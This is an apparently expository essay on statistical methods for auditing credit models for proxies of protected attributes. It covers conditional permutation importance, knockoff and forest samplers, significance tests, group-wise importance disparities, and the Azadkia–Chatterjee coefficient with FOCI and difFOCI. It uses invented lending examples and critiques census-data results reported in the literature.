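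Suppose two columns in a lending dataset both record whether an application arrived before noon. Half of each group applied before noon, and the time of day is unrelated to default. A model scores everyone at 0.30 plus 0.2 times the first column minus 0.2 times the second, so every applicant's score on real data is 0.30. After the auditor shuffles the first column within groups, the two columns differ for half the applicants, whose scores move by 0.2. The error rises by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, the same as for high debt, although the column carries no information about default.

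Real models produce milder versions of this. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) analyzes a linear model containing an irrelevant feature that correlates with useful ones. Because training data are finite, the irrelevant feature gets a small coefficient and the other coefficients are slightly wrong. When the auditor shuffles the irrelevant feature across all records, its score settles at twice its coefficient times its covariance with the error that the other coefficients leave. More test data does not shrink this value, so with enough of it the auditor will conclude that the feature is important.

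Shuffling within groups removes only the part of this problem that comes from group differences. People with a low income and a large mortgage may be rare in both groups, yet shuffling income within groups will create many such records, and the model may behave erratically on them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) treats these extrapolation errors as a flaw in every method that shuffles without restriction. König and colleagues see some value in unusual combinations, because they reveal parts of the model's mechanism that ordinary records never use. Both positions are reasonable, but an auditor looking for proxies cares about applicants who could exist. If a feature has a positive score given the protected attributes, the auditor should therefore measure it again with the correlated inputs added to the conditioning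 set. Once that set contains all the model's other inputs, the score can be nonzero only if the feature is associated with the outcome.

### What a zero score leaves open

A feature can score zero even when it and the outcome are dependent given the conditioning set. The model may not use the feature. For example, high debt would score zero in the neighbourhood-only model, despite its 20-point gap in default rates. The loss may be insensitive to the association, as squared error is when a feature changes only the spread of the outcome. Effects in different groups can also cancel out.

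The neighbourhood flag's score of zero is informative because the model clearly uses the flag and a table of default rates confirms the result. With real data, an auditor who finds a score of zero should check that predictions change when the feature does. If they don't, the score is zero because the model ignores the feature, and it is little evidence about the data.

### Indirect influence and a missing confounder

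The two simulations by König and colleagues are simple enough that one can calculate what each score should be. In the one with an unwanted influence and an accepted variable, the accepted variable was the unwanted influence plus random noise with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The first feature was the accepted variable plus noise with an SD of 0.3, and the second was the unwanted influence plus noise with an SD of 1. The outcome was the sum of the two features plus noise with an SD of 0.5. König and colleagues trained the regression on 90% of the records and measured importance on the rest.

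The fitted coefficients were within 0.01 of 0 for the unwanted influence and the accepted variable, and within 0.01 of 1 for the two features. The values below assume coefficients of exactly 0 and 1, which make each feature's expected score twice its remaining variance given the conditioning set.

| Conditioning set | First feature (through the accepted variable) | Second feature (direct from the unwanted influence) |
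|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| Unwanted influence | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Accepted variable | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Both | 0.18 | 2.00 |

The scores König and colleagues estimated moved in the same directions. In the last two rows, the second feature's score falls from 3 to 2. Under the second theorem, this can happen only if the accepted variable does not fully explain that feature's link with the unwanted influence.

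In the other simulation, the variable withheld from training was a confounder, meaning that it affected both the features and the outcome. The regression's coefficients show how a model estimates the missing confounder from the other features. The copy of the confounder had noise of 0.5. The correlated feature had noise of 1 and its own effect on the outcome. The best linear estimate of the confounder therefore gives the copy a weight of 2/3 and the correlated feature a weight of 1/6. These weights explain why the copy's coefficient was 0.67 and the correlated feature's was 1.17, its true effect of 1 plus 1/6.

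This design implies that conditioning on the confounder should reduce the copy's score from 1.11 to exactly 0 and the other feature's from 5.44 to 2.33. The score of the feature unrelated to the confounder should stay at 2. The reported results followed this pattern. In the first of 30 runs, every score differed significantly from zero at the 1% level except the copy's score given the confounder.

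Both simulations used linear effects and normally distributed variables, the easiest conditions for resampling a feature correctly. They confirm that the theorems describe what happens when resampling works, but lending data rarely meet those conditions.

### When the conditioning set contains more than race and sex

Race and sex usually have only a few recorded values, so resampling a feature given them requires no statistical model. In *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) call grouping the records and permuting within each group a "simple and well-known fix" for a categorical conditioning variable. If the feature and the outcome are independent within groups, every within-group arrangement of the feature's values is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the data.

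Shuffling within groups fails for income, or for any variable with few repeated values, because almost everyone would be alone in their group. A common response is to divide income into bands and shuffle within those. But two variables that are independent at every exact income can still be associated within a band. Among people earning between $40,000 and $60,000, those near the bottom may have both more debt and more defaults. Shuffling debt within the band breaks that association, so debt appears to matter even if it is irrelevant at any given income.

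Auditors who add continuous variables therefore have to estimate how the feature depends on the conditioning set. Chamma and colleagues use a regression to predict the feature from the other variables, then shuffle the prediction errors among the records and add them back to the predictions. Each person keeps the part of the feature that the other variables explain and receives someone else's unexplained part. This works if the size of the errors does not depend on the conditioning variables. Incomes probably violate that condition, since they vary more within some occupations than within others.

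Another approach uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. Blesch and colleagues point out that this requirement can be stricter than the task needs and that a knockoff generator must be refitted for each conditioning set. They also discuss conditional subgroups, a method that uses decision trees to find groups of similar records and shuffles the feature within each group. This must also be redone whenever the conditioning set changes.

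Their own method uses an adversarial random forest. It first shuffles every column independently to make fake records, then trains a random forest to tell real records from fake ones. To do this, the forest has to split the data where the columns depend on each other. The procedure then draws new fakes from the forest's leaves, the small sets of records at the ends of its trees, and trains another forest. It repeats this until the forest can no longer do better than chance. By then the columns are roughly independent within each leaf, so the overall distribution is a weighted mixture of simple ones.

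The method replaces the income of, for example, a woman in group B with high debt by choosing a leaf, with more weight on leaves where such people are common, and sampling an income from that leaf. An auditor can change the conditioning set without training another forest if the forest's training data included the protected attributes.

Blesch and colleagues first checked the method on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 records and ten correlated features. One feature had no effect, and the others had effects of increasing size. At the 5% significance level, tests flagged the irrelevant feature about 5% of the time, the expected rate. They always detected strong enough effects, except when a linear model was fitted to a nonlinear relationship. Very small leaves made the replacements too similar to the originals and weakened the test, while large leaves preserved too little of the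 dependence between features and produced extra false positives.

A second experiment is closer to an audit that includes race, because two of its four features were categories with ten levels each. Standard knockoffs, which treated the categories as normally distributed numbers, detected the relevant categorical feature only in very large samples. The forest and a knockoff method designed for mixed data did much better. Drawing 20 replacements per record instead of one improved power and made error rates more stable, and the forest needed far less computation to draw them than the knockoffs did.

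Blesch and colleagues also applied the method to 8,645 hourly records of bicycle rentals. Conditioning on the season sharply reduced the importance of temperature, as expected. Conditioning only on whether it was a working day raised the importance of both temperature and the hour. They attribute this increase to interactions, since commuters and holidaymakers ride at different times. That explanation is hard to reconcile with König and colleagues' second theorem. Working days and holidays have the same 24 hours, so exact resampling given the type of day should leave the hour's score almost unchanged, however strong the interaction. Imperfect sampling is a more likely cause. An auditor can check a sampler in the same way by conditioning on a variable known to be unrelated to the feature and confirming that the score does not change.

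Burk and colleagues provide an R implementation of relative feature importance with a choice of samplers, and note that the Python package *fippy* also offers the method.

### Testing whether a score differs from zero

Because audits use finite samples, even an irrelevant feature will rarely score exactly zero. For categorical protected attributes, the shuffles themselves provide a test. The auditor chooses a statistic that would be large if the feature mattered, computes it on the real data and on M within-group shuffles, and calculates

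p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

Berrett and colleagues prove that such p-values are valid when the shuffles follow the correct conditional distribution. In the invented data, a natural statistic is the number of defaulters with a given feature. For the neighbourhood flag, the real count and the shuffles' average are both 180, so p is about one half. For high debt, the real count is 200, while the shuffles average 150 with a standard deviation of about 7. A shuffle will almost never reach 200, so with 999 shuffles p will be 0.001, the lowest possible value.

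An auditor can also test the model's error directly with conditional predictive impact. For each test record, the auditor subtracts the loss on the original data from the loss after replacing the feature. The importance score is the average of these differences. The auditor then divides the score by its standard error in a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the score is reliably above zero. With 1,000 records and one shuffle, the standard error for the neighbourhood flag within groups is about 0.002, so a test at the 5% level would detect only scores above roughly 0.003.

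Burk and colleagues demonstrate the test on 5,000 simulated records in which the outcome depends on features x1 and x3. Feature x2 has no effect on the outcome, but its correlation with x1 is 0.8. When they shuffled x2 across all records, a random forest's squared error rose by 0.152. When they replaced x2 with a knockoff that preserved its correlations, the error rose by only 0.004, with a p-value of 0.11.

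Researchers have disagreed about whether the t-test is valid. Chamma, Thirion and colleagues argued that a similar statistic follows a normal distribution in large samples when the feature is irrelevant. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, show that this need not hold. As a model learns, its predictions stop depending on an irrelevant feature. The differences in loss and their variance then shrink towards zero, and the normal approximation fails.

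They propose either widening the confidence interval or using a Wilcoxon test, which relies on the ranks of the paired differences. With the Wilcoxon test, the false positive rate exceeds its target by at most the distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions. They tried both on breast cancer data to which they had added an artificial irrelevant feature. The Wilcoxon test identified important features while controlling false positives, whereas the wider interval was so conservative that it identified no features as important.

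The problem is less serious for an audit of a proxy. A lender's model without race will keep using the neighbourhood flag however much data it trains on, because the flag remains its best source of information about group. In the neighbourhood-only model, each within-group shuffle changes about 320 of the 1,000 scores, so the variance does not vanish and the t-test remains reasonable.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also prove that conditional importance is doubly robust, meaning that an irrelevant feature's score tends to zero if either the sampler is accurate or the model has learned to ignore the feature. This helps explain why, in their simulations, resampling produced more stable scores for irrelevant features than retraining the model without them. But the theorem assumes that the model has access to the conditioning variables. An auditor who conditions on race when the model lacks it cannot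 expect the model to ignore a proxy for race, and so must rely on the sampler being accurate. Exact within-group shuffling provides an accurate sampler when the auditor conditions only on race and sex, but an estimated sampler needs checking.

The paper also explains that, for an ideal model under squared error, resampling a feature once increases error by twice as much as removing the feature and retraining would. For example, the neighbourhood flag's ordinary score is 0.0072, twice the 0.0036 by which using the flag lowers error compared with predicting 0.30 for everyone. This relation does not hold when the model lacks a conditioning variable. Low income has a within-group score of 0.0059, more than twice the 0.0016 by which adding it to a model that already includes group would lower error. The score is this high because the deployed model's predictions for low earners and others differ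 by 18.4 points, while the true gap within each group is 10 points.

All these tests of a model's error need records from outside the training data, which can be scarce for small groups. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid the need to hold out records by replacing the feature twice. The first replacement comes from a regression on the other features, and the second comes from a regression that also includes the outcome. If the feature is irrelevant, knowing the outcome does not help to predict it, so the two replacements have the same distribution and the model's losses should not differ systematically. If the feature matters, the second replacement is closer to the feature's true value and produces smaller losses. The guarantee is exact when the two regressions are known and approximate when analysts must estimate them. The method could suit an outside auditor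 who cannot find out which records a vendor used for training, as long as both regressions include the protected attributes.

An auditor who tests many features will find some significant scores by chance. Burk and colleagues recommend the Holm correction to limit the chance of any false positive, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the features declared important. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid for independent tests and for some positively dependent ones (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). In a proxy audit, a false positive means that a pure proxy appears to predict default within groups and so escapes suspicion. A strict correction reduces that risk but makes a legitimate feature more likely to look like a proxy.

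### Reporting scores group by group

A within-group score is still an average over groups, weighted by their size. Suppose the lender trained a model on past borrowers from group A alone, with job change as the only input. The model predicts a 30% default rate for job changers and 10% for everyone else, which is correct for group A. In group B, job changers default at 30% and everyone else at 50%, so the model ranks group B's applicants in the wrong order.

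Shuffling the job change feature within group A raises the error for that group by 0.02. Shuffling it within group B lowers the error by 0.02, because the model predicts more accurately for that group with random values than with the real ones. The two groups are the same size, so the overall score is zero, and shuffling across everyone also gives zero. Only the separate scores show that the feature improves predictions for group A and worsens them for group B.

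| Model | Shuffled column | Score in group A | Score in group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job change only, trained on group A | Job change | +0.0200 | −0.0200 | 0 |
| Job change and neighbourhood flag | Job change | +0.0072 | +0.0072 | +0.0072 |
| Job change and neighbourhood flag | Neighbourhood flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other two rows describe a model trained on both groups that can combine the two columns. It treats a job change as a good sign in flagged neighbourhoods and a bad sign elsewhere. Job change has a positive score in both groups. Shuffling the flag within groups preserves everything it reveals about group, so its within-group score is zero, even though job change would be useless to this model without the flag. Across everyone, the flag's score is 0.0144, twice its value in the neighbourhood-only model. An auditor who saw only the within-group zero might think the lender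 could drop the flag without losing accuracy.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, define a feature importance disparity as the absolute difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole data set. They motivate the measure with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. If a majority steers its bright students towards finance and a minority steers its bright students towards mathematics, each subject predicts ability in only one of the groups. A classifier that selects finance students will then do well overall but miss the minority's best candidates.

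The number of possible subgroups grows quickly when protected attributes combine, so Chang and colleagues developed an algorithm to search for the subgroup with the largest disparity. They applied it to four data sets on student grades, reoffending, bank marketing and income, using several measures of importance. In about half the cases, subgroups that combined several attributes showed larger disparities than any subgroup based on a single attribute.

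In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of prior offences was much more important in a subgroup that made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African American men. Training a separate model for that subgroup reduced its false positive rate by 7.5% and raised accuracy by 7%. Removing the feature also narrowed the disparity somewhat, but noticeably reduced performance. The result could reflect a real difference in how well past offences predict future ones, or a difference in policing that affects the records of both. Chang and colleagues therefore present a large disparity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bias.

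The disparity also depends on the measure of importance. LIME and SHAP, two of the measures that Chang and colleagues used, explain individual predictions without using the outcome. The model trained on group A responds to a job change in the same way for everyone, so LIME and SHAP would show no disparity between the groups. Separate regressions of default on job change would show a disparity, with coefficients of +0.2 in group A, −0.2 in group B and 0 overall. The general definition allows any measure of importance, so an auditor can also use the within-group rise in error, which gives a disparity of 0.02 for each group.

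## Selecting features after conditioning on race, sex or both

Relative feature importance describes an existing model. Lenders also have to decide which columns to give a new model. They can do this with a feature selector, a procedure that uses only the data to list the columns worth keeping. Some selectors can hold race and sex fixed during selection. The columns that then drop off the list may be proxies for race or sex, but a selector can also drop a column for unrelated reasons.

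### The coefficient T

Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, proposed the coefficient on which these selectors rest. They call it T, and it measures how much a feature adds to the prediction of an outcome beyond what other variables already provide. For a feature X, an outcome Y and protected attributes S,

T(Y, X | S) = ∫ E[Var(P(Y ≥ t | X, S) | S)] dμ(t) / ∫ E[Var(1{Y ≥ t} | S)] dμ(t).

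Here t is a threshold for the outcome Y, 1{Y ≥ t} equals 1 if Y reaches t and 0 otherwise, and the integrals average over thresholds drawn from μ, the distribution of Y. Suppose Y is the number of days a payment is late, and t is 30. Within a group, the chance of being at least 30 days late may vary with the feature. The numerator is the within-group variance of that chance, and the denominator is the within-group variance of 1{Y ≥ 30}.

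T lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given S, because the chance that Y reaches any given threshold is then the same at every value of X within a group. It is 1 exactly when X determines Y within each group, because every such chance is then 0 or 1 and the two variances are equal. If S alone determines Y, T is undefined because nothing remains to predict.

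The formula becomes much simpler for a yes-or-no outcome such as default, coded 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Every outcome is at least 0, so the threshold t = 0 adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. At t = 1, the event Y ≥ 1 is default itself. The weight on this threshold is the overall default rate, which multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves

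T = (average within-group variance of the predicted rate) / (average within-group variance of the outcome),

where the predicted rate is the default rate among people who share both a group and a value of the feature.

In the invented data, the outcome variance in a group with default rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in group A and 0.24 in group B, or 0.20 on average. When the groups are pooled, the default rate is 30% and the variance is 0.21. The numerator for low income is the variance of the predicted default rate within each group. In group A, the predicted rate is 28% for a fifth of people and 18% for the rest, so this variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0016. It is the same in group B, and dividing it by the average outcome variance gives 0.0016 / 0.20 = 0.008.

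| Feature | Variance of predicted rate, all applicants | T without group | Variance of predicted rate, within groups | T given group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag | 0.0036 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt | 0.0100 | 0.048 | 0.0100 | 0.050 |
| Low income | 0.0085 | 0.040 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| Job change | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.050 |

For a yes-or-no outcome, T is also the partial R² from regression analysis. It is the reduction in squared error from adding the feature to the best model that uses group alone, as a fraction of that model's error. Adding high debt lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.19, so T is 0.05. For other outcomes, T is a weighted average of the partial R² values across the thresholds.

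The value for high debt rises slightly, from 0.048 to 0.050, because fixing group reduces the total variance. Debt accounts for 0.01 of the variance in both cases, but fixing group removes the other 0.01 that group accounts for. Debt is therefore no more informative among people of the same group. Low income keeps a fifth of its value, much as it did when measured in bits. Even the largest values in the table are far below 1 because no single column predicts most of the variation in default.

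### Estimating T from nearest neighbours

To estimate T from a sample, Azadkia and Chatterjee give each record i two partners. The first, N(i), is the record closest to i on the conditioning variables alone. The second, M(i), is the record closest to i on the conditioning variables and the feature together. If several records are equally close, the procedure picks one of them at random. Write Rᵢ for the rank of record i's outcome, meaning the number of records whose outcome is no larger. The estimate is

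Tₙ = Σ (min{Rᵢ, R_M(i)} − min{Rᵢ, R_N(i)}) / Σ (Rᵢ − min{Rᵢ, R_N(i)}).

If the feature helps predict the outcome, second partners should resemble the original records more closely than first partners do. With a yes-or-no outcome, the ranks take only two values and the formula reduces to counting defaulters:

Tₙ = (number whose second partner defaulted − number whose first partner defaulted) / (number whose first partner repaid).

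In the invented data, a first partner is a random member of the same group. On average, 20 of group A's 100 defaulters and 80 of group B's 200 have a first partner who also defaulted, so 100 do in total and the other 200 have a first partner who repaid. If the second partner must also match on high debt, 110 defaulters have a second partner who defaulted, and the estimate is (110 − 100) / 200 = 0.05. If the second partner must instead match on the neighbourhood flag, the number stays at 100 and the estimate is 0.

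These are averages over many random draws, and a single draw can be far off. With 1,000 applicants, the random choice of partners alone typically moves the estimate by almost 0.06, more than the true value for any feature in the table. High debt would get an estimate of zero or less about one time in five, and the neighbourhood flag would get a positive estimate about half the time.

When every column is categorical, the auditor can avoid this noise by calculating T directly from default rates, as in the table. The result still varies with the sample of applicants. With two groups and 1,000 applicants, the calculated T for a yes-or-no feature that is irrelevant within groups averages about 0.002 and exceeds 0.006 about one time in twenty. The T of 0.008 for low income is only slightly above 0.006.

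Nearest neighbours are more useful for continuous variables, whose rates can't be listed in a table. In one simulation, Azadkia and Chatterjee used two random numbers between 0 and 1 as features and the fractional part of their sum as the outcome. The second feature alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but it determines the outcome once the first is fixed, so it is an extreme version of job change. With 1,000 records, about 95% of the estimates for the second feature lay between −0.07 and 0.07 without conditioning, and between 0.88 and 0.94 given the first.

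The estimate needs far more data as the number of continuous variables grows. Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that, under smoothness conditions, its error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of records and k is the number of conditioning variables plus one for the feature. Halving the error takes about four times as many records when k is 2 and about a thousand times as many when k is 10.

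### FOCI

Azadkia and Chatterjee built a selection algorithm on this estimate and named it FOCI, for Feature Ordering by Conditional Independence:

1. Estimate T between the outcome and each feature, with nothing held fixed, and select the feature with the highest value.
2. Hold the selected features fixed, estimate T for each remaining feature, and add the one with the highest value.
3. Repeat step 2 until the highest value is zero or negative.

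FOCI has no settings to tune and assumes no particular form for the relationship between features and outcome. It aims to select a sufficient set, meaning that the features left out add no information about the outcome beyond those selected. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 2,000 records, the outcome depended on products and sines of three features. FOCI selected exactly those three more than 90% of the time, while standard methods based on linear models almost never did.

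A sufficient set can be small even when many other columns are informative. Azadkia and Chatterjee ran FOCI on 19,967 records of Polish companies, with bankruptcy as the outcome, and it selected five of the 64 features. A random forest trained on those five had a mean squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.020 for a forest trained on all 64. Many of the other 59 columns may well predict bankruptcy by themselves, but they add little to the chosen five.

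FOCI can select a proxy for the protected attribute if it doesn't condition on that attribute. Suppose the lender runs FOCI on the neighbourhood flag and job change, with job changers spread evenly across neighbourhoods as before. In a sample large enough to ignore noise, the flag has a T of 0.017 and job change has a T of 0, so FOCI selects the flag first. Given the flag, job change also has a T of 0.017, because the flag partly reveals group. FOCI therefore selects both.

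An auditor can instead put group in the conditioning set before the first step. Job change then starts with a T of 0.050 and the flag with 0. FOCI selects job change and stops because the flag still adds nothing. But the lender could not build a useful model from job change alone, because it is useful only with group or a stand-in for it.

### difFOCI

The FOCI estimate jumps whenever a record's nearest neighbour changes, so analysts cannot optimise it with gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters in many small steps. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective for Better Feature Learning* (Pavasovic, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smooth version called difFOCI. It replaces the nearest neighbour's rank with a weighted average of the ranks of all other records. A record at distance d has a weight proportional to e^(−βd), so closer records count more. The paper's fairness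 experiments set β to 5.

As β grows, the weighted average approaches the rank of the nearest neighbour. Pavasovic and colleagues prove that the smooth estimate converges to T if β goes to infinity first and the number of records second. The theorem does not cover a fixed β of 5, which only experiments support.

FOCI adds one feature at a time, whereas difFOCI considers all of them together. It multiplies each column by a learned weight before measuring distances, so a column with a weight of zero has no influence on which records count as close. The version that conditions on protected attributes works as follows:

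1. Standardise the columns and draw a starting weight for each at random, from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.1.
2. Estimate T between the outcome and the weighted columns, given the protected attributes.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the estimate, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. Set every weight between −0.1 and 0.1 to zero, which drops those columns.

In one test without protected attributes, the outcome was the sum of the sines of three features, multiplied by 1, 2 and 3. The learned weights were in roughly the same proportions, but a weight does not estimate a feature's own T. In an unlimited sample, multiplying a column by any nonzero number does not change T, and adding a column to a set never lowers the set's T. Weights therefore fall because, in a finite sample, an irrelevant column separates otherwise similar records and makes their neighbours less informative,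 so shrinking that column raises the estimate of T. Training also includes weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero.

Step 2 evaluates the columns jointly, so a column can drop out because of other columns as well as the protected attributes. The procedure also doesn't penalize a column for revealing group membership. Low income would keep its within-group value of 0.008 even though four in five low earners belong to group B. Pavasovic and colleagues say only that the objective "heuristically seems to favor" features that predict the protected attribute less well. They also say the fairness experiments are not their paper's main focus.

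The way race is coded also matters when similarity is measured by distance. The American census numbers its race categories from 1 to 9, with White as 1, Black as 2 and Asian as 6. This is harmless with exact nearest neighbours, because nearly everyone has a match in the same category. With soft neighbours, a Black applicant would count as closer to a White applicant than to an Asian one. Auditors can avoid this by giving each race its own yes-or-no column.

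### Columns dropped from the census data

Pavasovic and colleagues applied difFOCI to two prediction tasks drawn from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. One is to predict whether a worker earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other is to predict whether an adult has a job. Both tasks come from Folktables, a software package that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Retiring Adult* to give fairness researchers an alternative to the old Adult data. The table lists the columns that difFOCI dropped and corrects an error in the original.

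| Task | Dropped given race | Dropped given sex | Dropped given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Occupation | Class of worker | Occupation, class of worker, place of birth |
| Employment | Marital status, ancestry | Marital status, ancestry, citizenship, recent move | Marital status, ancestry, citizenship, recent move, education, nativity |

The paper swaps the labels of the two rows. It lists occupation, class of worker and place of birth under employment, but the official definitions by Ding and colleagues include those columns only in the income task. It lists ancestry, citizenship, recent moves and nativity (whether a person is native or foreign-born) under income, but they belong only to the employment task. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) gives the same list of columns for the income task. The correction also makes sense of the results, because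 an occupation column would make it too easy to predict who has a job.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the data come from. Pavasovic and colleagues first say they used 2018 data from Alabama, but say California when describing the income task. The sample sizes they report, 1,664,500 for income and 3,236,107 for employment, are the national totals in Ding and colleagues. California's 2018 data have 195,665 and 378,817 records, according to *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. Yet the reported racial shares, 62% White, 17% Asian and 5% Black, suggest the data came from California. Anyone trying to reproduce the table would have to try the Alabama, California and national data.

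Even with the rows corrected, the table is weak evidence that the dropped columns are proxies, and occupation is the clearest case. If the method dropped occupation because it only revealed race, surgeons and cashiers of the same race would be equally likely to earn more than $50,000. The method also kept occupation when it conditioned on sex, although men and women often do different jobs.

A more likely explanation is the way occupation is encoded. The survey has about 500 occupation codes, but the income task has only ten columns in the paper, as in the original definition. This suggests that occupation is a single numeric column. Distances between occupation codes mean little, so the column could make neighbours less informative even though occupation itself predicts income well.

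The table also doesn't show which features difFOCI drops without conditioning on anything, and it might have dropped occupation in that case too. Ancestry is also among the dropped columns, but in these data it records only whether a person reported one ancestry or several, not which, so its removal doesn't show that difFOCI dropped a stand-in for race.

### Student and bank data

The other two data sets do have a comparison with selection without conditioning. One covers pupils at two Portuguese schools, with a good final grade as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute. difFOCI dropped four of 30 columns without conditioning and eleven when conditioning on sex. The other covers customers of a Portuguese bank, with the purchase of a term deposit as the outcome and marital status as the protected attribute. difFOCI dropped none of 20 columns without conditioning and one when conditioning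 on marital status.

Pavasovic and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, so these runs differ in their training settings as well as in conditioning. On the student data, the conditional version used ten times as much weight decay, half the learning rate and half as many passes through the data. On the bank data, it used fifty times as much weight decay. The seven extra columns could therefore reflect the training settings as well as sex. A fair comparison would run both versions with the same settings and starting weights.

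To find out how much conditioning reduces accuracy, Pavasovic and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the selected columns and measured its log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The last two columns of the table show their figures converted to error rates.

| Data set | Log-loss, no conditioning | Log-loss, conditioning | Implied error rate, no conditioning | Implied error rate, conditioning |
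|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 8.41 | 8.52 | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Bank | 2.68 | 2.90 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Income | 7.65 | 7.92 | 21.2% | 22.0% |
| Employment | 7.81 | 7.97 | 21.7% | 22.1% |

These losses are implausibly large for predicted probabilities, since giving every person a 50% chance would produce a log-loss of only 0.69. They make sense if the software scored yes-or-no decisions, because common implementations then assign a loss of about 36 to each mistake and almost zero to each correct answer. The student results support this explanation. The scores of the ten competing methods are all whole multiples of 0.277, which is 36 divided by 130, and 130 is about a fifth of the 649 pupils in the data.

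On this reading, conditioning raised the error rate by less than one percentage point on every data set, and the increase on the student data is well within the variation between runs. On the income task, six of the ten competitors had a lower loss than the conditional version of difFOCI, and three simple statistical filters did slightly better than the unconditional version. Pavasovic and colleagues' claim that both versions beat the other methods therefore does not hold on every task.

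In a separate experiment, Pavasovic and colleagues tested whether the protected attribute could still be recovered. They used a neural network that learns new features from combinations of columns, instead of a weight for each column. They trained one network to predict the outcome from the ordinary columns, without the protected attribute, and another to predict the outcome from features learned under the conditional objective. They then trained further networks to predict the protected attribute from the last layer of each outcome network.

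| Data set | Accuracy on outcome, ordinary / conditional | Accuracy on protected attribute, ordinary / conditional | Accuracy of always guessing the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (marital status) | 90.1% / 89.4% | 70.9% / 63.8% | 60% |
| Student (sex) | 75.7% / 72.7% | 71.2% / 48.9% | 50% |
| Income (apparently sex) | 81.3% / 83.0% | 66.0% / 52.7% | 50% |

The protected attribute in the income task must have been sex, or something similarly balanced, because always guessing "White" would have been right 62% of the time. Recovery of sex fell almost to chance, while accuracy dropped three points on the student data and did not drop on the income data. Recovery of marital status remained about four points above chance.

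This is the most encouraging of the fairness results, but it does not validate the lists of dropped columns, which came from the other version of the method. The result also depends on the network used to try to recover the attribute, and a better one might succeed. The objective does not penalise revealing group membership, so a lender that needs group membership to stay hidden would have to test for that on its own data. Pavasovic and colleagues have an objective that directly penalises this kind of dependence, but they used it to stop image and text classifiers from relying on irrelevant cues.

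### Dropping out only under joint conditioning

difFOCI dropped place of birth from the income task, and education and nativity from the employment task, only when it conditioned on race and sex together. Pavasovic and colleagues suggest that such features may be entangled with both attributes at once, and leave the question for future work. A variation on the invented data shows how this can happen.

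Suppose the 1,000 applicants consist of 250 men and 250 women in each of groups A and B. The default rate is 40% among women in group A and men in group B, and 20% among men in group A and women in group B. A flag is present for 80% of the people in the two high-risk combinations and 20% of the others. Within each combination of group and sex, the flag is unrelated to default.

| | Defaults among flagged | Defaults among others |
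|---|---|---|
| Men, group A | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Women, group A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Men, group B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Women, group B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All of group A | 90 of 250 (36%) | 60 of 250 (24%) |
| All men | 90 of 250 (36%) | 60 of 250 (24%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

Overall, flagged applicants default 12 percentage points more often than the rest, and the gap is the same within group A, within group B, among men and among women. T is therefore 0.017 without conditioning, given group alone and given sex alone. Within each of the four combinations of group and sex, the gap is zero, so T given both attributes is 0 and the flag predicts default only as a proxy for the combination.

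An auditor who checked the attributes one at a time would find nothing wrong. Half of each group and half of each sex have the flag, so the flag alone does not help predict either attribute. The default rate is 30% in both groups and both sexes.

FOCI would fail in the same way, even if group and sex were among the available columns. Neither predicts default on its own, so FOCI would select the proxy flag first. Given the flag, neither group nor sex adds any predictive power on its own, so FOCI would stop with only the flag selected. Its guarantee of finding a sufficient set does not apply here, because it requires that adding some single column always improves an insufficient set. Azadkia and Chatterjee mention adding two or more columns at each step, which would find group and sex together. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, which is one reason difFOCI evaluates all columns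 at once.

Conditioning on a second attribute can also return a dropped column to the selection, as conditioning on group does for job change. In the census results, every column that dropped out after conditioning on one attribute also dropped out after conditioning on both, but an auditor cannot assume that this will always happen.

The census results do not establish that place of birth or education behaves like the flag. Education would have to be uninformative about employment among people of the same race and sex once the other columns are known, which is hard to believe of education by itself. An auditor can check this by estimating T for each column alone, first given race, then given sex, and then given both. Large values given each attribute separately and a value near zero given both would match the flag. A substantial value in all three cases would mean that difFOCI dropped the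 column for some other reason.

### Other reasons for dropping a column

The most common of these reasons is redundancy. Citizenship and nativity overlap almost completely, because the citizenship column separates people born in the United States from naturalised citizens and non-citizens. When difFOCI conditioned on sex in the employment task, it dropped citizenship and kept nativity, which may reflect this overlap and have nothing to do with sex. When it conditioned on race and sex together, it dropped both columns. Redundancy can explain that result only if other columns carried the same information.

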